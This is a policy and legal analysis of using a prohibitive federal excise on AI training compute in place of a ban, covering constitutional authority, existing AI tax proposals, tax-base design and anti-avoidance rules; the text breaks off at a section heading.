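# Using a prohibitive federal tax on AI training compute in place of a ban

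## Why a tax might be used instead of a ban

A prohibitive tax has a rate so high that few or none will pay it to do what is taxed. Under such a tax on AI training, the US Congress would heavily tax the computing power used in the largest training runs, the long computing jobs that produce the most capable models, so that companies would run fewer of them or none. Training would stay legal, and a company could still go ahead if it paid the tax. Congress would be relying on its power to tax rather than its power to regulate commerce, the usual basis for a federal ban.

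An excise is a tax on an activity, a use or a transaction, rather than on a person or on owning property. One possible version (the example excise) would charge for each 10^24 arithmetic operations in a training run beyond the first 10^26. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations would be taxed on 2 × 10^26 of them, or 200 units. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations would not be taxed.

### What Congress may do

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists. A state legislature can ban something simply because it considers it harmful, but Congress must base a ban on one of its listed powers, most of which are in Article I, section 8. That section ends with the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws suited to carrying out its listed powers.

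Most federal bans rest on the commerce power, Congress's authority to regulate commerce among the states. This power covers the channels of interstate commerce, such as roads and wires; its instrumentalities, and the people and things moving in it; and economic activities that substantially affect it. The last category matters most. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that it covers marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because all such growing taken together affects a national market. But in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun to school is not an economic activity.

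Most large commercial training runs probably fall within that limit. A developer buys chips and data from other states and countries, spends very large sums, and sells the result nationwide. Drafters in Congress already work from this view. The *GRID Act* (2026), a bill on the power supply of data centers, opens with a finding that building and operating them fits all the commerce categories. The finding does not bind a court, and it concerns the buildings rather than the training done in them, but the same reasoning applies fairly easily to training.

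The tax is therefore mainly a fallback in case the Supreme Court narrows the commerce power. It might also matter for a university or charity that trains a very large model and never sells it, or for a company that keeps a model for its own research, although *Raich* suggests that Congress could cover even these cases as part of regulating a national market.

### How a tax can reach further

The Constitution lists Congress's power to tax separately from its power to regulate commerce. Article I, section 8, clause 1 gives Congress power "To lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises" for broad purposes, "to pay the Debts and provide for the common Defence and general Welfare" of the country. The clause does not require the taxed activity to be commerce or to cross a state line. In the *License Tax Cases* (1867), the Supreme Court named a few limits, including a bar on taxing exports,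 and said that within them the power "reaches every subject, and may be exercised at discretion".

A prohibitive tax is meant to change what people do, which raises the question of whether Congress's motive could make it invalid. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) that the Supreme Court has never struck down a tax solely because Congress had a regulatory purpose. Its main example is *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), in which a challenger argued that a federal license tax on dealers in certain firearms was really a penalty meant to suppress a trade that only the states could regulate. The Court upheld the tax, observing that "Every tax is in some measure regulatory". In that case and others, the Court did not ask whether Congress could have regulated the activity directly. The modern authority is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which upheld a charge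 on people without health insurance as a tax.

Congress makes an activity a taxable event and sets a rate. Some people who would have done the activity at the old price then decide not to at the new one. The law does not forbid anything, and a lawyer defending the tax would rely heavily on that fact.

However, the Supreme Court has rejected a tax used as a fallback before. Congress first tried to suppress child labor under the commerce power, but in 1918 the Court held that the power did not extend that far. Congress then imposed a ten percent tax on the net profits of employers who knowingly used child labor, and in 1922 the Court struck that down as a disguised penalty. The 1918 ruling was overruled long ago, and the Congressional Research Service describes the Court as having since limited the reach of these older decisions. But the episode still weakens the argument for a tax as insurance.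 A Court hostile enough to rule that the commerce power does not cover AI training may also reject a tax that does the same job, and that is when the tax would be most needed. The law is also unsettled. On October 19, 2026, the Court agreed to decide whether the taxing power supports the federal ban on home distilling.

A tax might also be easier to pass than a ban. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but tax bills can pass by simple majority through budget reconciliation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of the possible instruments, lists this as one of the main advantages of taxing AI, and another is that the government already has people who assess, audit and collect taxes. A prohibitive tax is less certain to qualify for reconciliation. Under a Senate rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is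 merely incidental to its policy aim, and a tax that nobody is expected to pay is open to that objection.

### Training compute, and why policy aims at it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

There are two ways to estimate the number of operations in a training run. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26, operations. The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time.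 For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and reach 40% of that in practice, together do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and complete 10^26 in about 29 days.

The two estimates should roughly agree, which is a large part of compute's appeal as a measure. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins, and an outsider can check the figure if they know how many chips ran and for how long. Nobody can measure a model's danger in advance with nearly as much confidence. Compute also loosely tracks capability, because models trained with more of it have tended to be able to do more. Frontier training, meaning runs at or near the largest scale yet reached, needs so many chips in so few places that only a handful of companies can do it, so a high threshold affects almost no one else. Governments have used such thresholds before. President Biden's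 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk.

Faivre and Cen give an economic argument for taxing at this point in the chain. They argue that a tax on use suits harms that grow with use, such as electricity demand, but that the tax should sit close to production when the harm comes from production and cannot be undone, as with the unrestricted release of a frontier model without safeguards. For catastrophic risks, however, they suggest taxes on excess or windfall profits rather than on training compute, because size thresholds are "brittle" and companies will restructure to stay under them. That worry is fair, but a profits tax takes money from developers after the model has been trained and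 gives them little reason not to train it. Faivre and Cen partly concede this when they say that a profits tax does not price particular harms at the margin.

### Who has proposed taxing AI, and what for

Proposals to tax AI multiplied in 2026. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, and Roll Call, in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), describe most of the federal ones. Sorted by aim, they look like this:

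| Main aim | Proposal | What it would tax |
|---|---|---|
| Helping displaced workers | Sen. Ron Wyden's draft bill | Gross receipts of data center operators, at a low single-digit percentage |
| Helping displaced workers | Rep. Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044 | AI tokens, at a rate tied to the unemployment rate |
| Covering local costs | Rep. Andrea Salinas's Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102 | Data center electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
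| Revenue for social programs | Sen. Elizabeth Warren's plan | Energy use of data centers |
| Public share in the profits | Sen. Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825 | The largest AI companies, once, payable in stock |
| Slowing AI | None of these | |

The sponsors are open about their aims. Wyden's plan first appeared in August as the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which states that the tax "will not end data center development". When he released draft text on October 23, the Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), described the excise as a way to fund worker assistance. Salinas wants data centers to pay for the strain they put on their surroundings, and expects $1.76 billion a year for uses such as affordable housing, public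 lands and hazardous waste cleanup. Sanders's bill would move half the stock of the biggest AI companies into a public fund. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, put the fund's starting value at around $7 trillion and the first year's dividend at about $1,000 per American. Because the fund would depend on AI companies' profits, stopping those companies would undermine it.

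Casar's bill comes closest to using a tax as a deterrent, but it would discourage companies from replacing workers and isn't aimed at large models themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the tax would help cancel out the tax break companies get when they automate a job.

The proposed rates are also too low to stop a frontier training run. If the 29-day run described above draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, and chips rent for $2 an hour, it would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours and cost about $139 million in chip time. Salinas's tax would add a little under $1 million, or 0.7%. Wyden's would add about $4 million if the rate came out at 3% and the whole rental counted as receipts. Techstrong IT estimates that even a 1-gigawatt site running all year would owe only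 about $87.6 million under Salinas's bill.

Slowing AI comes up in the tax debate mostly as an objection. Sen. Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if Congress taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, also treats slower development as a harm to avoid and favors funding retraining instead. One exception is a tax design by Calero that is meant to slow AI.

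### Whether any bill taxes training itself

No bill before Congress appears to put a tax on training compute, but the idea has been proposed. Korinek (2026), in *Future tax policy*, lists computing power among the common proposals for what to tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, call a tax on the computing power used to train models a leading proposal, but they don't name a sponsor and doubt that it would work well. Two surveys of AI taxes appeared in October 2026, Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence*, by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, and Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Ramzanali lists ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation and five general reforms. None of the 34 is named as a tax on training. The closest are a cloud computing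 tax and a computer equipment tax, and both would also apply to much besides training.

H.R. 10044 is the hardest case to classify. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) describes it as an excise on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, and says that it covers companies that develop one. Frontier developers would therefore pay the tax. But the bill's official title refers to a tax on "token usage", which suggests that the tax applies to running a model rather than making one. Training also processes trillions of tokens, so a broad enough definition of usage could include it. Neither the title nor Casar's own account describes the bill as a tax on training, though, and Faivre and Cen conclude that token taxes in general miss upstream training.

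Taxes on data centers reach AI training incidentally, because training happens in data centers. A company that trains in its own data center has no sales to tax, so the plan by Wyden's staff would assign the largest operators a minimum level of receipts, based on the cost of running the site plus a profit markup. The plan would therefore tax in-house training at the same low rate as streaming video.

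### The contrast with an outright ban

Members of Congress who want to stop frontier AI development have proposed bans. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The same two men are behind two of the taxes in the table, but those are meant to raise money rather than stop development.

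A prohibitive tax would combine the two. Their ban depends on what a system is or can do, which someone has to judge, while the example excise depends on a count of operations. The excise also leaves a lawful way to train for any company that has enough money, or a backer with enough, whereas a company that builds a forbidden system under the ban breaks the law however much it is willing to pay. That is a serious defect in the excise if the worry is that a single run could be catastrophic. Congress cannot simply remove the lawful choice, because it is part of what makes the charge a tax.

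Anyone drafting such a tax meets the questions in a fairly fixed order:

1. What exactly is the taxable event, and who owes the money when one company owns the chips and another trains the model?
2. Does the charge satisfy the Constitution's own rules for federal taxes, such as the rule that revenue bills start in the House?
3. What would make a court call it a penalty?
4. How high can the rate go before that happens, and how high must it go to change a developer's mind?
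5. Does the tax have to raise any money, given that a perfectly prohibitive one raises none?
6. Which supporting rules (registration, reporting, inspection, criminal provisions) can Congress attach to collect it?
7. Would developers in fact stop, or would they pay, move abroad or train just under the line?

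## Deciding what is taxed and who pays

Drafters have to choose a tax base, which is what the government measures and taxes. They could tax the chips a company owns, the electricity its data centers use, the hours its chips run, the operations in a single training run, or all the computing a company uses for research in a year. Any of these would make frontier training more expensive, but they differ in what else they would make more expensive and in how easily a company could avoid the tax.

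### Taxing the hardware or its use

In *The future of tax policy*, written for Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish taxes on a stock of capital from taxes on a flow of services. A stock tax applies to owning hardware, so a company pays the same whether its chips are busy or idle. A flow tax applies to what the hardware produces. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid stock taxes for now, because they discourage investment, and would tax AI services when consumers buy them. They compare a tax on compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

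The example excise taxes a flow, but it applies while a company is building a model, and Korinek and Lockwood would exempt AI development altogether. Their main objection is that a government seeking revenue should raise it without making the economy less productive. This objection is much weaker against a tax meant to reduce one kind of production. They also accept that a tax can be worth some lost efficiency if it steers technology in a better direction, though the benefit they have in mind is higher wages.

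Once a company has paid a yearly tax on owning chips, another training run adds nothing to its bill. The tax might stop the company from buying chips, but it gives a company that already has 100,000 of them no reason to use them for something other than training. A tax on ownership is also harder to defend as an excise. Even so, Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, reads the tax on owning chips as the more common proposal.

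### Comparing the five bases

The training run for xAI's Grok 4 can serve as a reference point for all five. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 operations, used 246 million hours on H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) and 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million.

| Tax base | Grok 4's training in that unit | What else the tax would hit |
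|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 100,000 H100s for about 102 days | Every other use of the chips |
| Electricity | 310 million kilowatt-hours | Everything else in the data center |
| Accelerator-hours (hours of AI chip time) | 246 million | Experiments and customer use, unless the law excludes them |
| Operations in one run | About 5 × 10^26 | Very little, if the threshold is high |
| Yearly research compute | The run plus that year's experiments | All of a large developer's research |

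Electricity is the easiest to measure. Faivre and Cen note that utilities already meter it, and that Virginia lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data center electricity use. But a meter reading doesn't show whether the power was used for training or for video streaming. And because electricity is a small part of the cost of training, doubling the cost of the Grok 4 run would take a tax of about $1.58 per kilowatt-hour, while Epoch AI assumes that the power itself costs 8 to 20 cents. The data center's other customers would all pay that rate too.

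A tax on chips would also fall mostly on companies that Congress didn't intend to stop, because most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI.

Accelerator-hours are a closer measure of training compute, and cloud companies bill for them. But chips differ in speed, so a developer that switched to chips twice as fast would halve its tax while training the same model. Congress could convert hours on each chip to hours on a standard chip, but the conversion would depend on the chip's speed, so the government would be counting operations indirectly.

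A tax on operations has the advantage of tracking the size of the training job itself. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is unusually easy to measure, report and verify compared with data or algorithms. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) grants that operations may be easier to audit than tokens, but objects that they are a poor measure of the economic value that AI displaces. That is a good reason not to fund worker assistance with a tax on operations, but it has little bearing on a tax meant to limit large training runs.

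Taxing training runs by size has two weaknesses. First, outsiders often can't tell how large a run was. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so under the example excise the run might be untaxed or taxed on 100 units. The government would depend on the developer's own records. Second, size is only a loose guide to ability. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5.

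The idea of taxing training runs by size is a few years old. Zvi Mowshowitz argued early on, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, for taxing training runs instead of the use of models, with the tax rising faster than the size of the run. He thought a tax on use would push developers towards fewer and more powerful models. Around the same time, two participants in an AI policy hackathon proposed, in a forum post, a tax on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, training compute is roughly proportional to this product, so the tax was close to a tax on operations. However, it would have missed some training, because a developer can train on the same data several times, or have the model practice on problems and learn from its own attempts.

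### Calero's tax on research compute

The most developed recent design uses the last base in the table. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), proposes three layers:

- a hard cap on the compute that each company may spend on research and development in a year
- a progressive tax on research compute in the range just below the cap, starting high enough to spare small companies
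- a cap on the compute in any single training run, as a backstop

He would let a company earn a higher research cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely. He also suggests a separate tax on using the most capable models, to slow job losses.

Calero targets research as a whole because most new methods come from it. He estimates that the final run, which produces the released model, takes only about a tenth of a company's research compute. The rest goes to experiments, generating training data and models that are never released, none of which a tax on final runs alone would cover.

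The estimate is reasonable but rests on little data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share of that spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Their share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. For instance, if OpenAI's final runs reached 40% of the chips' top speed and its experiments 20%, final runs would have been about 18% of its research operations.

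Two of Calero's three layers are bans, which Congress would have to base on the commerce power rather than the taxing power. The middle layer is a tax, and it is the hardest to administer because someone has to sort thousands of computing jobs into research and everything else. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting the compute that serves customers from a company's total compute. But he admits that a company could label research as customer use, and says this is one reason for the cap on single runs, because a large training run is harder to mislabel.

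The example excise applies to single training runs for the same reason. The drawback is that most research stays untaxed. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, for both research and customers. A final run costing $1.4 billion would be less than 3% of that.

### The example excise

The tax on a run is:

tax = r × max(0, C − T)

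C is the number of operations in the run and T is the threshold, both in units of 10^24 operations, and r is the rate in dollars. The threshold is 10^26 operations, so T equals 100. The "max" prevents a run below the threshold from getting a refund.

A run of 10^27 operations has a C of 1,000 and 900 taxable units, so every $1 million added to the rate adds $900 million to the bill. This is a realistic size for a leading model in 2026. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

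The tax applies only to operations above the threshold, so the bill does not jump when a run crosses it. If the threshold were 100 units of compute, a developer that used 101 would owe tax on one unit. If crossing the threshold made the whole run taxable, the same developer would owe tax on all 101 units, and many developers would stop their runs just short of the threshold.

A fixed threshold will catch more models every year. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Congress could raise T each year on a set schedule so that the tax applies only to frontier models. But training methods also improve, so a run of 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably produce a much better model than one in 2025, which is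 a reason to leave T alone or even lower it. The example excise keeps T fixed.

### What the run costs before tax

The run in the example costs $1.4 billion, assuming a price of $1.40 per 10^18 operations. That price is based on chips like those in the 29-day run described earlier, rented at $2 an hour each and running at 40% of their top speed. Each chip completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^18 operations cost about $1.39.

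Real prices vary widely around this. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 give $0.98. They also imply that the chips ran at about 56% of their top speed, which is high, so either xAI was very efficient or the estimate of operations is too high. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and 15% to 35% of top speed for ordinary training, which gives $1.20 to $5.60. They chose low speeds partly because they were modeling H800s, which have slower memory and connections than H100s, so a leading US developer's price should be nearer the bottom of that range. $1.40 still looks like a fair middle figure.

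All the dollar costs scale with the assumed price of chip time, which is $1.40 in the baseline. At $0.98, the run costs $980 million and each unit of 10^24 operations costs $0.98 million, down from $1.4 million. At $2.80, costs are double the baseline. The number of taxable units stays at 900 whatever the price, so a fixed tax per unit becomes larger relative to the cost of computing as computing gets cheaper. These costs cover chip time for the final run only. If final runs are a tenth of research compute spending, compute for the whole program behind this run would cost about $14 billion at the baseline price.

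### Splitting a run or a company

The obvious way to avoid the tax is to split one run into several. A developer could train for 10^26 operations, call the result a finished model, and then start a "new" run from it. Ten such runs would total 10^27 operations without any of them exceeding the tax threshold.

The remedy is to make the count follow the model. Whoever trains a model further starts from the operations already in it, and owes the difference:

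tax on new training = r × [max(0, C after − T) − max(0, C before − T)]

Under this rule, the first of the ten runs is untaxed and each of the other nine is taxed on 100 units, for the same total of 900 units. The hackathon plan similarly charged for the difference between a model's starting and final states.

Calero warns that caps on each company encourage developers to split into several companies. A yearly tax on research would need rules that combine the compute of all companies under common ownership. The example excise avoids most of this problem and needs such rules less, because a model's compute count stays with the model whichever company does the next stage of training.

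A developer could also have several teams train parts of a model separately and then combine the parts. When anyone combines the parts' parameters, the law should add together the operations used to train them, counting any shared starting model once. Separate models that only pass messages to each other are harder to handle. Adding their operations together would also cover ordinary software that calls on several models, so drafters probably have to leave them out and accept the gap in coverage.

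### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor what scored well. Most of the computing goes into making the attempts, which is technically the same activity as answering a customer's question. If Congress defined training as the operations that adjust a model's parameters, much of this computing would go untaxed. The definition should also cover producing and grading attempts when the developer uses the results in training.

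The tax would still be lighter on reinforcement learning, which Denain and Wu assume reaches only 5% to 20% of a chip's top speed. At 10%, with chips at $2 an hour, 10^18 operations cost about $5.56, or four times as much as in the example. A tax on each operation would therefore be a quarter as large relative to the developer's spending, which would give developers a reason to shift work towards reinforcement learning. Congress could set a minimum count based on chip time, for example by treating every chip as having reached at least 30% of its top speed, but a company with faulty equipment would then pay for operations it never performed.

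Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. Calero would count any computing that a company controls, including computing it buys from others, if the output helps its research. A narrower rule suits a tax on single training runs. It would count the operations that generate training data and assign them to the first model trained on that data, so that the same operations are not taxed twice. The rule should exclude conversations with real customers, since those operations had another purpose, but it should not let a company pose as its own customer.

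The count should not include the compute used to train a model that generated the training data. Otherwise, a small company that trained on a few thousand answers from GPT-6 Astra would have 10^27 operations added to its count. However, this exclusion lets developers copy some of a large model's abilities into a smaller one untaxed.

A tax that counted only floating-point operations (FLOP) would miss the AI work that chips do with whole numbers. Chips also run faster with less precise numbers. The tax should cover both integer and floating-point operations, as Biden's 2023 order did, and count each operation once, whatever its precision.

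### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually for a particular task. Under the rule that a model's count includes its earlier training, a hospital that fine-tunes a model trained with 10^27 operations is over the threshold from its first operation. Its tax would be tiny. At a rate of $1 million per 10^24 operations, it would owe $10,000 for a fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations. But thousands of businesses that pose no danger would have to file returns.

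An allowance would solve this. Each taxpayer might get up to 10^24 operations a year tax-free for further training of other companies' models, which would cost $1.4 million at the assumed price of computing. The allowance should not apply to anyone who works for the original developer or hands the improved model back to it. Without that condition, a frontier developer could spread the last stage of its training across hundreds of contractors.

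Some fine-tuners will not know how many operations it took to train the model they started from, especially if a foreign company released it. The Treasury could publish a figure for each widely used model and let taxpayers rely on it unless they have better records.

### Rented chips

Many developers train on chips owned by someone else, who may be a competitor. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google. Faivre and Cen list developers, deployers and data center owners as possible taxpayers, and say the choice depends on who can be made to pay and whose behavior the tax should change.

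The developer is a better choice of taxpayer than the company that supplies the chips, because the developer decides how large the run will be and knows what it is for. If Anthropic rented chips from SpaceX, SpaceX would know how many Anthropic used and for how long, but might not know whether Anthropic was training a model or serving customers. The law could define the taxpayer as the company that directs the run and receives the trained model. If two companies do that together, each should be liable for the whole tax.

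A developer might try to avoid the tax by setting up a company with almost no assets to do the training, taking the model and letting the company go bankrupt. Congress should therefore make whoever acquires the model liable for the tax. Cloud companies are more useful as a source of information than as taxpayers, and Sastry and colleagues list reports from them as one way governments could track large-scale training.

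### Training abroad

If the tax covers only operations on chips in the United States, a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. Albrecht expects a US compute tax to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever taxes are low and electricity is cheap. The wording of the tax law can address some of this avoidance.

American companies are simpler to tax. The law can cover their training runs wherever the chips are, and it should explicitly include their foreign subsidiaries, because tax law generally treats a subsidiary organized abroad as a foreign company. A US developer that used 10^27 operations to train a model in Canada would then owe tax on the same 900 units.

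Congress would need a different rule for foreign developers. It could tax the first commercial use in the United States of any model above the threshold, unless someone has already paid the tax on its training. The federal tax on ozone-depleting chemicals is a precedent, because it also covers imported products made with them. Mowshowitz similarly says that, as a last resort, the government can look at a model in use and ask whether anyone paid. The rule should cover internal use as well as sales, or a company could train a model abroad and use it privately in its US offices without paying the tax.

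Openly released models are a difficult case. If a foreign company trains a model with 10^27 operations and puts it online for free, the first US business to offer it to customers could face tax on all 900 units, even though it had no part in the training. Congress could charge only businesses that had some part in the training, but that would let these models in untaxed. It could instead charge the first large host, but that would keep most of them out of the US market. No rule about use in the United States would apply to a foreign company that trains a dangerous model and never offers it there.

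### Exemptions for research and government

Albrecht argues that any definition of taxable compute will be either so narrow that companies avoid the tax by relabeling their work, or so broad that "it taxes everything with a processor". He adds that lobbyists will target each exemption, whether for medicine, climate or national security. The threshold of 10^26 operations addresses much of this objection. Reaching it costs about $140 million at the assumed price, so phones, video games and nearly all university work fall far below it. Weather simulations don't count because they don't train a model.

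A research exemption is also hard to justify, because few academic projects would need one, while every frontier developer can describe its work as research. Exemptions for charities and safety work are hard to justify too, because a model trained with 10^27 operations by a nonprofit is as capable as one trained by a company. If Congress wants to support large academic projects, it can give them grants, which have a visible cost.

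The federal government has a better claim to an exemption, since taxing its own agencies would only move money between federal accounts. But a contractor could train a model for the Defense Department tax-free and then sell it to other customers. The exemption should therefore cover only models that an agency owns and keeps for its own use, and the full tax should be due if the model or a copy of it goes to anyone outside the government.

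## Meeting the Constitution's rules for federal taxes

The example excise can probably satisfy the Constitution's express rules for federal taxes. Congress must divide direct taxes among the states by population, apply excises uniformly across the country, leave exports untaxed and start revenue bills in the House. The Senate's budget rules will probably give sponsors more trouble than any of these, because they work against a tax that raises little money.

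### Taxing use rather than ownership

A direct tax is, roughly, a tax on people or property, while indirect taxes, including excises, fall on activities or transactions. The U.S. Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Moore v. United States* (2024), a case about a tax on shareholders in foreign companies. Congress must apportion a direct tax, which means setting the total and collecting from each state in proportion to its population. According to the Court, Congress appears not to have passed an apportioned tax since the Civil War.

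Suppose Congress wanted to raise $1 billion a year from a tax on AI chip owners, apportioned among the states by population, and two states each had 10% of the population. Chip owners in each state would owe $100 million in total. If the first state had a million chips and the second had ten thousand, the tax would be $100 a chip in the first and $10,000 a chip in the second. A state with no AI chips would have nobody to pay its share.

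The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Hylton v. United States* (1796), a case about a yearly tax of $1 to $10 on carriages. The justices held that the tax was not direct, partly because apportioning it would produce absurd results in states with few carriages. They suggested that only head taxes and land taxes were direct. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), the Court added taxes on personal property and on income from property to the list of direct taxes. The Sixteenth Amendment reversed *Pollock* for income taxes in 1913, but the Court said in *Moore* that property taxes are still direct.

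A yearly tax on owning chips could be classed as indirect under *Hylton* or direct under *Pollock*, and a challenger would probably have the better argument that it is direct. In *NFIB*, when the Court upheld the charge on people without health insurance, it treated taxes on personal property as a recognized kind of direct tax, and a chip is personal property. The tax's defenders could respond that chips are spread as unevenly as carriages were in *Hylton*. They could also cite an 1815 law, noted by the Congressional Research Service, that taxed household furniture and watches every year without apportionment. In *Moore*, the Court expressly left open how to treat taxes on "holdings, wealth, or net worth", and the line between direct and indirect taxes is still unclear, as the Independence Institute's *Moore v. United States and the Uncertainty About "Direct" and "Indirect" Taxes* argues.

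The example excise is much safer. In *Fernandez v. Wiener* (1945), the Court said that Congress may tax "a particular use or enjoyment of property" without apportionment. A company with 100,000 idle chips would owe nothing under the excise, while a developer that owned no chips would owe the full tax if it trained a large enough model on rented ones. A challenger could use the logic of *Pollock* to argue that taxing the use of a chip amounts to taxing the chip, but the Court in *Moore* described the Sixteenth Amendment as rejecting that kind of reasoning, at least for income, and most uses of a chip would remain untaxed. A separate opinion in *Moore* describes indirect taxes as ones that people could avoid by adjusting their behavior, and a developer can avoid the excise by training a smaller model.

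Congress could still lose this advantage through careless drafting. A yearly charge for possessing a model trained above the threshold, or a minimum charge on idle chips, would look like a property tax. If the law assumes that every chip reached at least 30% of its top speed, it should do so only for the hours the chip spent on a taxable run.

### The same rules in every state

An excise is uniform if it applies in the same way wherever the taxed activity takes place. The example excise meets this requirement because it charges the same rate for a training run in Texas as for one in Ohio. The rule does not require each state to bear an equal share, so the tax would be uniform even if most of the money came from a few states with very large data centers.

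Exemptions are a greater risk. In *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 1980 tax on domestic crude oil that exempted oil from certain wells in the far north, mostly above the Arctic Circle. Oil producers elsewhere argued that a tax with a geographic exemption could not be uniform. The Court unanimously disagreed, because Congress had based the exemption on the cost and difficulty of drilling there and was not simply favoring Alaska. But it said it would look closely at any tax defined by geography.

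That closer look is necessary because, as a Heritage Foundation essay points out, the basic test does not limit how Congress defines what it taxes. Congress could tax only "tobacco grown in Maryland" and claim that the tax was the same wherever such tobacco existed. Similarly, a compute tax might include a lower rate for training in one senator's home state, added to win a vote. If Congress wants to favor training that uses surplus hydroelectric power, it should give the lower rate to developers in any state who use it.

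### Training at home and selling abroad

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court enforces this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it held that a federal excise on premiums paid to foreign insurers could not be applied to policies covering exported goods. An earlier case had treated a tax on insuring exports as a tax on the exports themselves, and the Court declined to overrule it. Congress therefore cannot avoid the export rule by taxing something closely tied to the shipment instead of the goods themselves.

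Congress can, however, tax goods before anyone begins to export them. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Court allowed a charge on tobacco that had not yet left the factory and might never go abroad. Training happens even earlier, because the developer has no finished model to export until the run ends. The tax on a run of 10^27 operations would be the same whether the developer used the model only in its own offices or sold access to it in Japan.

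A charge on exported chips would be different. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China. The administration had banned the sales in April and reversed the ban in July, but it held back the export licenses. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The Commerce Department approved the licenses two days after Nvidia's chief executive agreed to pay.

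The Tax Policy Center describes the payments as an export tax in effect, and apparently an unconstitutional one. The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, but the Center notes that the payments were hardly optional if the companies could not get licenses without them. The government could also call the payments a fee, since the Supreme Court allows fees that compensate the government for a service to exporters. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Court upheld a charge of 10 or 25 cents for a stamp on packages of tobacco bound for export. But that charge did not depend on the tobacco's value, while the payments are 15% of revenue and so rise with every sale. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court rejected a port charge based on the value of exported cargo.

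A charge for copying a model to a foreign data center would raise the same objection as the Nvidia payments. The government might argue that a digital file is not an "article", as a federal appeals court held of cruise passengers. Congress would not need to test that argument if it taxed training instead.

The government exemption in the example excise needs some care. If the full tax becomes due when a federal agency gives a model to an outside buyer, a transfer to a buyer abroad would make the export itself trigger the tax. Congress could make the tax due earlier, when the agency decides to release the model to anyone outside the government.

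### Starting in the House

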